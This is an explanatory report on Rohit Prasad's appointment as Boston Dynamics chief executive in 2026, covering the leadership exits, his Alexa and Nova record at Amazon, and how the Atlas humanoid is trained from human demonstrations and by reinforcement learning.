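# Rohit Prasad's Appointment as Head of Boston Dynamics and the Plan to Mass-Produce Atlas Robots

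## The appointment, the company and the seven-month vacancy

Boston Dynamics is an American robot maker based in Waltham, Massachusetts, best known for videos of machines that walk, dance and do backflips. The Korean conglomerate Hyundai Motor Group, which includes the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia, has controlled it since 2021. On Tuesday, October 6, 2026, Boston Dynamics named Rohit Prasad as its chief executive, and he started the next day. Prasad came from Amazon, where he had been head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa and for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

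In January, before Prasad took over, the group announced that it wanted a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028 and would then start putting robots to work across its manufacturing sites, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*, a Reuters report. His predecessor, Robert Playter, stepped down in February. Several other senior people left around the same time, and the finance chief ran the company until Prasad took over.

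The fullest report of the announcement is INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026). The company said it hired Prasad to speed up what it calls its Physical AI strategy, by combining advanced AI with its existing robotics, and to bring more intelligent machines to market. It also expects him to join its board of directors, though this still needed approval when he started. Jaehoon Chang, vice chair of the group and chair of the Boston Dynamics board, described the hire as combining Boston Dynamics' robotics and the group's manufacturing, logistics and mobility with Prasad's "proven ability to turn AI into products at global scale".

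The Korean version of the news was a little more guarded. 권 (2026) reported in *보스턴다이나믹스 새 수장에 '알렉사' 주역 프라사드*, for the business site Newsway, that the company plans to use the group's industrial operations to test how useful its AI and robots are there in practice, and to move from development to sale more reliably. So in October 2026, the company still had to establish the practical use of its newest machines.

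### The terms in the announcement

"Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a machine. A chatbot takes in and returns text, while a physical AI system takes in camera images and readings from a robot's joints and produces movement. Journalists often add understanding to the definition, as in The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026), but a factory manager can only check whether the machine detects a component and puts it where it belongs.

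A humanoid robot has roughly human form, usually two arms and two legs, and its makers intend it for places built for people. The argument for this shape is that a factory already has aisles, shelves and workstations that fit a human body, so a machine of similar build could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Nik Noel, a marketing vice president at Boston Dynamics, said "The world is built around humans" in press coverage that the company reproduces on its website. But a two-legged machine has to keep its balance while it works, and it needs many joints, each of which costs money and can fail. Atlas, the company's humanoid, has joints that turn all the way round, so it can move in ways that no person could.

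A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind today's chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Prasad led work on the Nova family of these models at Amazon. They appeal to robot makers because a robot with some general knowledge of objects and instructions might need less separate preparation for each new job. Boston Dynamics is relying partly on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for this technology. On January 5, 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a partnership to bring DeepMind's Gemini Robotics foundation models to Atlas. Researchers at both companies were to work on a range of industrial tasks, starting in car manufacturing.

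### From university laboratory to carmaker's subsidiary

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Leg Lab, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied legged machines. For most of its history, the company sold more research than robots. It became famous for BigDog, an early four-legged robot, and for a hydraulic version of Atlas that could jump and run an obstacle course.

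Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013. Google's parent, Alphabet, announced in 2017 that it would sell the company to the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Hyundai Motor Group took 80 percent in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.1 billion. 虎嗅网's *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, attributes all three changes of ownership to the unsolved problem of how to make money from such advanced robots. According to the article, Boston Dynamics was almost purely a laboratory under Google, SoftBank began to push for sales, and Hyundai wants the robots on its own production lines. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* that the group moved in July 2026 to buy SoftBank's remaining 9.65 percent.

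Two of the company's three robots have found ordinary customers, and neither is humanoid. Spot, a four-legged robot on sale since 2020, inspects industrial sites. The crew dismantling the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began using it in 2022 to survey the ruins. Stretch, which followed in 2022, handles boxes in warehouses. *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down* (Wessling, 2026) lists DHL Supply Chain, Gap and H&M among the companies that have shown interest in Stretch, and DHL has since agreed to take more than 1,000 additional units.

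Atlas is at a much earlier stage. Boston Dynamics showed the fully electric production version in January 2026. It said then that it would begin building the robots at its headquarters immediately and had already committed every unit for the year. The robots were to go to Google DeepMind and the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), a site at the group's car factory in Georgia where Atlas trains for factory work. Because Google DeepMind is a research partner and RMAC belongs to Boston Dynamics' owner, these commitments are weak evidence of outside demand. The company did not plan to add customers until early 2027.

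### Playter's exit and the interim chief

Robert Playter joined Boston Dynamics in 1994, rose to chief operating officer and succeeded Raibert as chief executive in the fall of 2019. On February 10, 2026, he emailed staff that he was stepping down, which he called an "incredibly difficult decision". The change took effect immediately, according to Hsiao's *Hyundai-controlled Boston Dynamics changes CEO as robots near market*, although his last day at the company was February 27. The company said he planned to retire.

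Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, served as interim chief executive until October while the board searched for a permanent successor. Korean reports, including *현대차 로봇사업 '수익화' 시동 첫 단추* (황, 2026) in Newsway, put the vacancy at about seven months. That is correct counting from the end of February, but it was nearly eight months from the day of Playter's email.

McMaster was interim chief when Boston Dynamics announced a new 323,000-square-foot facility in Waltham, which the state's lieutenant governor welcomed as a gain for manufacturing in Massachusetts. Such a large commitment under an interim chief suggests that the main decisions about expansion did not wait for the new chief. McMaster has since returned to her old job as chief financial officer, the title Estrada (2026) gave her on October 19 in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*.

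### The other departures

Others left both before and after Playter. Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer, left in the second half of 2025 after 22 years at the company, where he oversaw the development of its four-legged and humanoid robots. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) reported his hiring on November 21. The Independent reported that he is now DeepMind's vice president of hardware engineering. Less than two months after the Semafor report, DeepMind became Boston Dynamics' partner on Atlas, so Saunders now works for the company that is to supply part of the robot's intelligence.

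Scott Kuindersma, the vice president in charge of robotics research, announced his resignation in February 2026, within days of Playter's. He had joined in 2018 and was responsible for many of the dance and gymnastics routines that made Atlas famous. Star News Korea (2026) reported that his last day was February 27, the same as Playter's.

The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer left between Playter's exit and May 1, when Jones (2026) reported their departures, without naming them, in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* for the news site Semafor. Marc Theermann had been chief strategy officer since 2021 and still held the post in March 2025, when Boston Dynamics quoted him at the launch of a consulting service. Jones also reported that other robotics researchers and senior engineers had left. Within about nine months, the company had lost its chief executive and its heads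 of technology, research, operations and strategy.

### Why they left

Former employees told Jones that the board had pushed the executives out because it was unhappy that the company's lead over its competitors was shrinking. They also described pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai more quickly. Hyundai has said it wants "tens of thousands" of them in its car plants within a few years, but the former employees said Boston Dynamics was building about four Atlas robots a month in early 2026, a rate of 48 a year. The planned capacity is 30,000 a year, and the board might have lost patience over that gap. However, the company was then changing over from the prototype to the production version, so output would have been low in any case.

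A company spokesperson told Jones that the changes were meant to prepare Boston Dynamics for its next stage, in which it would need "a structure that supports our ability to mass manufacture robots". The spokesperson added that the company was quickly scaling up its capacity.

The first account rests on former employees, but Jones does not name them or say how many there were. Some of them perhaps left unhappily, and few employees of any company see what happens in its boardroom. The account does fit the circumstances. The directors had no successor ready in February, which is unusual for a long-planned retirement, and they answer to an owner that had publicly announced its production targets a month earlier. The account fits Saunders less well, because he took a senior post at one of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world and may have left by choice.

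The second account comes from the company, which was preparing for a stock market listing and had good reason to make the exits look orderly. As Jones quotes the reply, the spokesperson explained the purpose of the changes but did not deny that the board forced them. The spokesperson's description of the changes as "designed" to serve a purpose also fits poorly with Playter's email, which presented his resignation as his own decision. The spokesperson may have meant only the reorganization that followed the exits.

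The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because a board that wanted mass manufacture and thought its executives were moving too slowly could have removed them for the reason the spokesperson gave. The accounts differ on whether the executives left by choice and whether the board thought they had failed. The former employees' version seems more likely for Playter and the chiefs of operations and strategy, but it comes from one outlet's report citing unnamed sources, and no board member has confirmed it.

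Investors interpreted Playter's exit much as the former employees later would, but they approved of it. Hyundai Motor's shares rose 5.9 percent in Seoul on February 11, and Kia's rose 4.6 percent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *CEO of Boston Dynamics to step down*, quoted James Hong, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, who linked the rise to the resignation and called Playter's team "R&D-oriented". The rise is weak evidence about Boston Dynamics itself, because investors were reacting to what they hoped Hyundai would do next. Analysts at Daishin Securities also attributed the rise to a report that Spot robots were being used at a British nuclear plant.

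Star News Korea reported in February that some in the Korean industry linked the exits to the planned listing or to a general shift from research to business. Others in Korea asked why a company making either change could not keep its engineers. The same report mentions a planning team for the business that answers directly to Chang, the vice chair who also heads the Boston Dynamics board. If that is right, the man overseeing the group's commercial plans for the company also chaired the board that chose Prasad.

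However, Playter had himself been the commercial choice, which complicates the picture of researchers making way for business people. Raibert told Wessling that he had offered Playter the job in 2019 because it was time to steer the company away from pure research, and Playter's farewell email described his task as the "transition from an innovation lab to a sustainable, scalable business". Both Spot and Stretch went on sale under him. If Theermann was the strategy chief who left, he had also held a commercial role. Boston Dynamics (2021) had recruited him from Google to lead its commercialization strategy, with product, marketing and business development under him. So the board parted with people whose job had been to sell robots. Either it thought they had sold too few, or it wanted a different kind of business, one that would supply thousands of humanoids to a single very large customer.

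### Who runs the company now

Zachary Jackowski is now chief product and technology officer, a role that combines Saunders's old field with the product work that had been part of Theermann's. According to Hyundai Motor Group's *Zachary Jackowski, Chief Product and Technology Officer of Boston Dynamics*, an interview published to attract engineers, he worked on Boston Dynamics's Cheetah robots and then led the design of every generation of Spot. He says he is proudest of getting Spot to the point where customers liked it enough to buy "many tens" of them.

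His account of Atlas is mostly about supply and demand. He says that once the company had decided to make the robot a product, it needed design resources like those of carmakers and a supply chain for actuators, the motor units that move the joints. It brought in the group's parts maker, Hyundai Mobis, for both. It also needed some certainty that there would be buyers, so it studied what work robots could do in the group's own plants. These arrangements are a concrete example of the spokesperson's "structure", and they depend heavily on the company's owner.

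In May the company said it needed a structure for mass manufacture, but in October it hired an AI scientist who has never run a factory. That choice makes more sense if the group brings the manufacturing skill, as Chang's statement implies, because the board could then look for something else in a chief executive. AI expertise would matter if, as Huxiu's article argues, the obstacle to using Atlas in large numbers is the cost of adjusting it to each new job in a plant. Better models could cut the data and tuning that each job requires and let one robot's new skill pass quickly to the rest. On that view, a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year would be of little use while each robot still needed a team of engineers to set it up.

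It is less certain whether Prasad is the right person to bring that cost down. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that his background is mainly in AI, not robotics, although he has long experience with AI software inside a physical product. The company went further and, in Reuters' paraphrase, credited him with turning physical AI breakthroughs into commercial success. That stretches the term "physical AI", because an Alexa speaker can listen, answer and switch on a lamp but does not handle objects.

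## Rohit Prasad's record at Amazon with Alexa and Nova

Prasad has spent nearly all his career on speech and language software. He grew up in Ranchi, in eastern India, where the talking computers of *Star Trek* drew him to the subject, according to The Pioneer. He studied engineering at the Birla Institute of Technology, Mesra, and earned a master's degree at Illinois Tech in Chicago. He then worked for nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN Technologies, a research contractor near Boston, where he led machine-learning research and its use by the US government and commercial customers. Contract research usually produces a system for one client, so the evidence that he can build a mass product comes from his 12 years at Amazon.

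Prasad joined Amazon in 2013, the year before Alexa went on sale. GeekWire reported that he began with far-field speech recognition, which means recognizing speech from across a room. The software has to work in any customer's room, even when the microphone also picks up echoes, music and other people. This was probably the part of his work closest to robotics. He became Alexa's head scientist and, in late 2022 or early 2023, took over the whole Alexa business.

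### How Alexa handled a request

The original Alexa handled a request such as "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" in five steps. First, a small program on the speaker listened for the wake word, "Alexa", and sent the audio that followed to Amazon's servers. There, speech recognition software turned the audio into text. Another program matched the text to one of a fixed list of intents, here "set a timer", and picked out details such as "ten minutes". Alexa then passed both to the software that could act on them, which might control a timer, a lamp or a music service. Finally, it filled in a prepared reply, and a synthetic voice read it out.

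Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, described the system behind these steps as a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. The rules made Alexa respond to a familiar command the same way every time. However, it failed on requests nobody had foreseen, and customers learned to speak to it in short, stiff phrases.

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then hold a conversation. Alexa can keep its existing wake word and speech recognition and use such a model for most of the rest. The model reads the request together with the earlier conversation, works out what the person wants, writes the command for the lamp or the music service, and composes the reply. A customer could then say "I can't see, turn it all on" and the lights would come on, even though no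 one had written a rule for that sentence.

Former employees told Goldman about three problems with this design. The model wrote commands for other software unreliably and sometimes made things up. The team also lacked suitable training data. Its recordings were mostly of short orders, so it had to generate artificial conversations. Finally, separate teams adapted the model to their own areas, and training it for one area could make it worse at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the home team trained it on questions about lights and thermostats and the music team then trained it on music, it got worse at the home questions. One scientist compared finding a balance across 12 areas to a lottery.

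Robotics has similar versions of all three problems. A robot maker also has to get dependable actions out of a general model, has to create most of its own training data and wants one model to do many jobs. Prasad has therefore faced some of the difficulties that Atlas presents, although in a product that only had to send commands to devices such as lamps.

### Alexa's reach and its losses

The chair of Boston Dynamics credits Prasad with AI products "at global scale", and Alexa's sales and usage figures support this. Goldman puts sales at more than 20 million devices by 2017, and Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* reports roughly a billion interactions a week in 2018. By mid-2024 there were more than 500 million Alexa devices, and Amazon told Goldman that customers spoke to them tens of millions of times an hour.

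They were much less successful as a business. Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents cited in Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024. It lost more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. *Amazon Is Gutting Its Voice Assistant Alexa* quoted an employee's estimate that the division was on course to lose about $10 billion in 2022.

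These totals cover the whole division, which also sells Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so nobody outside Amazon knows what Alexa alone lost. Because Kindle and Ring made money, the unprofitable products, notably the Echo speakers, must together have lost more than the totals.

Amazon sold the speakers at or below cost because it expected people to shop by voice, but most users only checked the weather or set alarms. A former senior employee told the Journal of worries that Amazon had hired 10,000 people to build "a smart timer". An internal measure called downstream impact hid part of the problem because it credited a device with what its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. Two teams could each claim part of the same subscription. Boston Dynamics could have a similar problem because Atlas's main customer will be the company's owner, and the price one part of a group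 pays another may not show whether the robots are worth it.

Alexa's losses are weak evidence about Prasad's business judgment, because the pricing strategy came from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the devices chief, David Limp, and Prasad was a scientist for most of the loss-making years. But he never showed with Alexa, his best-known product, that he could make AI profitable, as Boston Dynamics now needs him to do.

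### The race to rebuild Alexa after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made Alexa seem outdated. The following summer, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Prasad in charge of the company's main work on large language models. *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) cited a leaked email from Jassy, to whom Prasad would report directly. The new artificial general intelligence (AGI) team was to build Amazon's own models, including the ones behind Alexa. Wayt reported in *How Amazon Built a Key AI Team* that nearly all of the team's executives and staff came from Alexa. Pearl, drawing on a 2024 profile in the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Prasad led thousands of people.

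In September 2023 Limp demonstrated a new Alexa that could chat about his favorite football team and write a message to his friends. Prasad called it a "super agent", and Amazon promised a free preview soon. The preview never reached the general public. A former employee told Goldman that the new version had not met the company's criteria for release, and a former manager said it was very hard to make such a system safe enough. Amazon said only that it was testing the feature on small groups of customers.

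Goldman spoke to more than a dozen former employees for the June 2024 article, and they described a team short of training data and newer chips. A research scientist said that the model behind the demonstration was trained on 3 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. The team had about a million examples for the later stage of training, compared with Llama's 10 million, and most of its chips were a generation old. Leaders including Prasad pushed people to work harder and to "get some magic" out of the model. Other former employees complained of impossible deadlines and of managers who did not understand the technology.

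Amazon called these details dated and said it had hundreds of thousands of suitable chips. It also denied that Alexa had become a lower priority. The former employees were anonymous, and at least one had been laid off, so some bitterness is likely. But later events mostly support their account. According to the Journal, Amazon planned to launch a paid Alexa as early as July 2024. A person who had worked on it said, "The technology isn't there, but they have a deadline". Amazon missed that date. It announced the rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025 and began early access the next month, about a year and a half after Limp's demonstration.

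Alexa+ also did not run on Amazon's models alone. Goldman (2025) reported in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* that by December 2025 Claude was answering some Alexa+ queries. Claude is made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. Relying on it was awkward for a company with its own large model team, but it was practical and got a product to customers.

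The episode can count for or against Prasad. Amazon held back a system that was not ready, despite pressure to respond to ChatGPT, and a maker of heavy machines needs the same restraint. However, Amazon had also shown the system on stage long before it could sell it. Boston Dynamics likewise showed Atlas about two years before its first planned factory deployments.

### Nova and the departure from Amazon

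Amazon introduced the Nova family, which included models for text, images and video, in December 2024 and promoted it to businesses largely on price. Prasad presented the second generation at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2025, along with Nova Forge, a service that lets businesses build their own versions with their own data. In an interview there with GeekWire, he objected to Silicon Valley's habit of treating AGI as "some kind of a god power". He said he wanted "generally intelligent systems that you can specialize for your purpose", which fairly describes what Boston Dynamics needs from the models in Atlas.

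About two weeks later, on December 17, Jassy announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Prasad had given GeekWire no hint that he was going. The announcement was part of a long message on Amazon's website about a reorganization, in which Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a veteran of Amazon's cloud business, in charge of the AGI team, chips and quantum computing. Jassy wrote that Prasad "has decided to leave" and, near the end, thanked him for building 12 foundation models that tens of thousands of companies were using.

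Jassy described Prasad's departure in friendly terms without giving a reason, but a chief executive would probably describe a forced exit the same way. The timing suggests that the departure was related to the reorganization. DeSantis was to report directly to Jassy, as Prasad had done, so Prasad would have lost either his post or his direct line to Jassy.

Jassy put Pieter Abbeel in charge of the team that builds Amazon's base models, one of the company's most important language-model jobs. Abbeel is a roboticist who had come to Amazon in 2024 from Covariant, a startup that made AI for warehouse robots. Ten months after his appointment, Boston Dynamics chose Prasad, a language specialist, as its head. Both companies evidently believe that skill with large models carries over between language and robotics.

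### Amazon's models since he left

Outsiders ranked Amazon behind its competitors throughout Prasad's time in charge. Chow (2024), in *Rohit Prasad*, a profile for Time's list of influential people in AI, wrote that the company trailed Microsoft and Google in language models, and GeekWire was still calling it a "fast follower" when Prasad left. In June 2026 DeSantis agreed, telling CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the heaviest jobs, as Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*.

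Amazon then stopped developing most of what Prasad had built. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Amazon was keeping its top models, Premier and Omni, and its image and video generators running only for existing customers. *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* (李), published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Omni lost priority less than a year after launch. A few products survived, including the cheaper Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, and Forge. Amazon also closed its AGI Lab, a research unit less than two years old, and moved the lab's staff and computing power to Abbeel's team.

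On December 1, 2026, that team released Ergo, its first large model, which anyone can download and modify. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo solved 65.4 percent of the software tasks in an internal test, more than any other downloadable model tested. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also downloadable, solved 58.6 percent, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, solved 85.3 percent. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon listed. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

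In late 2026, Amazon has a fast, cheap model that competes with the best downloadable ones but is well behind the best closed ones. Ergo is Abbeel's achievement more than Prasad's. The end of most of the Nova line reflects more directly on Prasad, although AI companies replace their models quickly and new managers often drop their predecessors' projects. Amazon still trails the leaders under new management, which also suggests that its problems were not due to one executive alone.

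### Whether his experience transfers

Alexa is the best argument for hiring Prasad. Few executives have taken an AI system from research into hundreds of millions of homes, and he did it in a physical product that combined microphones, speakers, on-device software and servers. He also knows how to manage a far larger organization than Boston Dynamics has needed so far to make a few robots a month.

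The argument against Prasad is that none of this hardware moved. Amazon's devices division did develop a home robot, Astro, at a cost of more than $1 billion, but sold it only by invitation. Boston University, where Prasad is on an industry advisory board, published a biography of him that does not mention Astro. 虎嗅网 points out that even with better models, Boston Dynamics would still have to sort out mechanical reliability, safety checks, maintenance, supply and cost. Prasad has no known record in any of these for a machine like Atlas.

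According to the same article, a wrong answer from Alexa usually just annoys one customer, who can repeat the question, while a wrong movement by a humanoid robot on a production line can stop the line, break equipment or injure someone. Atlas weighs about 90 kg, so even a fall is dangerous to a person standing next to it.

Factory robots also repeat their movements far more often than a family talks to a speaker. If a household gives Alexa ten commands a day and it gets 99 percent of them right, it will fail about once every ten days. A robot that picks up a car part every 20 seconds makes 1,440 picks in an eight-hour shift, so at the same 99 percent it would fail about 14 times. At 99.99 percent, one robot would fail roughly once in seven shifts, but the 25,000 that Hyundai wants would together fail about 3,600 times per shift. Most of those failures would be dropped or misplaced parts,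 but each might need a worker to step in, whereas Alexa's customers corrected its mistakes themselves at no cost to Amazon.

Prasad's weaker record in language models may matter less at Boston Dynamics, because Google DeepMind is supplying the foundation models for Atlas. The company needs someone who can adapt another company's model to a product and judge when the result is good enough to release. Alexa+ required both, and Prasad's team managed them, but late. He is new to making a heavy machine reliable among factory workers, and for that he will depend on the engineers who stayed at Boston Dynamics and on Hyundai's experience of running car plants.

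## The Atlas robot and how it learns a task

When Prasad took over, Atlas's body was more developed than its skills. The production model is 1.9 m tall, weighs 90 kg and has a reach of 2.3 m, according to its specification sheet (Boston Dynamics, 2026). It has 56 degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways it can move. An elbow that only bends has one, while a wrist that bends in two directions and also twists has three. More degrees of freedom let a robot reach around obstacles and fit its hands to oddly shaped parts, but its control software has more movements to coordinate.

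Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly, 30 kg repeatedly and 20 kg with one hand. A factory would have to plan around the 30 kg limit, because production line work repeats lifts all day. A battery lasts about four hours, or two with heavy lifting. When it runs low, Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps the battery for a fresh one in about three minutes. Recharging takes an hour and a half, less than a battery lasts even with heavy lifting, so one set of spares per robot should be enough for work around the clock.

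The older Atlas was hydraulic, with a pump that drove its joints using pressurized fluid. In April 2024, Boston Dynamics replaced it with an electric robot that is simpler, quieter and more efficient, as the company explained in *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid*.

The production version is simpler still. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, written in May 2026 by Atlas team members Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, describes a body with only two types of actuator, two identical arms and two identical legs. The designers also removed the cables that crossed the joints, which had been the main cause of actuator failures. A technician can replace an arm, a leg, a hand or the head within a few minutes. These changes should make the robot cheaper to build and repair, but only long use in a factory can show how often it breaks down.

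The specification sheet also lists cameras with a 360-degree view, touch sensors in the fingers and palms, and "fenceless guarding", which means Atlas should be able to work without a cage because it detects people nearby. This is harder for a humanoid than for an ordinary factory arm, because an arm can cut its power when somebody comes close, but a two-legged robot would fall over if it did that.

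### Learning from human demonstrations

A policy is the trained program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements. A large behavior model is a single policy that developers train on demonstrations of many tasks and can then adapt to new ones. Boston Dynamics published its main account of such a model for Atlas in August 2025. It had developed the model with the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), which belongs to one of Hyundai's biggest competitors. The work used a research version of the electric Atlas with 50 degrees of freedom.

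Training begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. The operator wears a virtual reality headset showing the view from the cameras in Atlas's head, and the robot copies the operator's movements. If the operator's hand moves 1 cm, so does the robot's. At first, Atlas could crouch and reach during demonstrations but could not move its feet. The team then put trackers on the operator's feet so that Atlas could also take steps and widen its stance. Separate control software keeps the robot balanced and stops its limbs from hitting each other.

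During each demonstration, a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the operator's commands. Staff review the recordings, throw out poor ones and label the rest with a description of the task.

The team then trains one neural network on all the tasks together. The network has 450 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the language models behind chatbots. It uses recent images, the joint positions and a written instruction to predict the next 48 movements of the hands, feet, torso and neck, which take 1.6 seconds at 30 movements a second. Atlas usually carries out only the first 24, or 0.8 seconds, before the network predicts again from new images. If a part slips, the next prediction can take the slip into account.

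The network could not learn well by averaging the demonstrations. If half the operators reached around the left side of a box and half around the right, the average movement would go straight into the box. TRI's models avoid this with a method called diffusion. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated run of movements and adds random noise, ε, to get a spoiled version, A. The network receives A, the observations O (the images, joint positions and instruction) and the noise level k, and it has to work out which noise the computer added. Training reduces the squared error of its estimate, ε̂:

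‖ε − ε̂(O, A, k)‖²

When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and removes its estimate of the noise in several steps until a usable movement remains. Different random starts can produce movements to the left or the right of the box, but rarely to the middle. Atlas's network uses a closely related method, flow matching, in which it learns the direction from the noise toward a demonstrated movement.

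Finally, the team tests the policy and uses its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Early versions for Atlas could not cope when a part fell on the floor or the lid of a bin closed. The operators demonstrated how to recover, and the team retrained the network with these demonstrations added, without changing its design. The advantage over conventional programming is that a skilled operator can correct the robot without writing code, but somebody first has to notice each kind of failure and demonstrate the remedy.

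The main demonstration took place in a mock workshop for Spot robots. Atlas took Spot's legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. It then pulled out a bin and filled it with face plates, and finally moved the remaining parts from another bin to a truck. One policy did all of this in an uncut video, with a new written instruction for each of the three stages. On a test stand with only Atlas's upper body, one policy also tied a rope, spread a tablecloth and handled a 10 kg car tire. The company found that it could usually run its policies at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the human demonstrations without much loss of performance.

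Boston Dynamics did not give the number of trials or the success rate for any of these tasks. An uncut video shows that the robot succeeded once, but not how many attempts came before. The published evidence therefore does not fully support the company's claim that "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it".

### The Toyota Research Institute's trials

The evidence is much better for a simpler machine. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tested the method on pairs of robot arms fixed to a table. The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, roughly a third of them its own and the rest from public collections. It then ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people who ran the real trials did not know which policy they were testing, a good practice that is unusual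 in robotics.

The main comparison was between two ways of teaching a network a task. One trained it from scratch on demonstrations of that task alone. The other first trained it on the whole collection (pretraining), then trained it further on the task (fine-tuning). The table gives the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned network had a significantly higher success rate. "Changed conditions" include different lighting, unfamiliar objects and a different robot station.

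| Tasks | Conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data | Normal | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data | Changed | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| New and simple | Normal | Not tested | 2 of 3 |
| New and simple | Changed | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex | Normal | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New and complex | Changed | Not tested | 1 of 5 |

Most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference between the two policies. Pretraining helped overall, but not on every task, and its clearest benefit on familiar tasks came when conditions changed. This matters in a car plant, where lighting, containers and the positions of parts vary.

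TRI LBM Team also found that fine-tuning a pretrained policy took a third to a fifth of the demonstrations needed to train an equally good policy from scratch. In the most striking case, setting a breakfast table with real robots, the policy trained from scratch never completed the task, even with all the demonstrations. A pretrained policy did better with 15 percent of them.

The success rates are a poor guide to factory work, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5 percent of 200 trials, and in 89 of the trials the robot never left its starting position. The team also found a coding error that had distorted part of the pretraining data. A smaller test with the error corrected gave similar results in normal conditions and better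 results in changed conditions, so the error probably made pretraining look slightly less useful than it is.

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained policies did about as well in simulation as policies trained from scratch for a single task, and they did worse on real robots in normal conditions. So the study supports large behavior models as a more efficient starting point for each job. It gives little support to the idea that a robot could do useful work as soon as it arrives at a factory, although Boston Dynamics promises in its specification sheet that Atlas "ships with physical intelligence out of the box".

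### Reinforcement learning for balance and strength

Boston Dynamics uses reinforcement learning for movements that are difficult or dangerous for an operator to demonstrate. In this method, a policy improves by trial and error. The computer scores each attempt and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely. Nearly all the attempts take place in simulation, because a real robot would be too slow and would break too often.

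Rodriguez and colleagues described how the production Atlas learned to squat, pick up a small refrigerator and carry it to an engineer. The team began with a simple animation of the movement and set rewards for staying close to it and for keeping the refrigerator in the right position in the robot's grip. Atlas practiced for millions of hours, far longer than a real robot could, in simulations that ran in parallel on graphics chips. The team then tested the learned policy on the real robot and used the results to improve the training.

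A policy that works in simulation often fails on a real machine, because no simulator reproduces friction, delays and sensor errors exactly. To make the policy less sensitive to these differences, the team randomly varied the refrigerator's weight, the floor's grip and the motors' strength during training, and pushed the simulated robot as it worked. The policy trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds, but the real Atlas moved a refrigerator of more than 100 pounds (45 kg) with loose objects shifting around inside it. This result gives some support to the 50 kg limit in the specifications, though both come from the same company.

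The two methods differ mainly in where the policy gets its information. A large behavior model copies people and relies heavily on cameras, so it suits tasks such as choosing a part and taking it off a shelf. Reinforcement learning needs an accurate simulation and a clear score, but no person has to show the robot how hard to push or pull. The refrigerator policy estimated the load from the robot's joints and posture instead of from images. A factory job can need both methods, and Boston Dynamics used both in 2025 to prepare Atlas for its first application, parts sequencing. In this job, the robot arranges car parts in the order the assembly line will need them.

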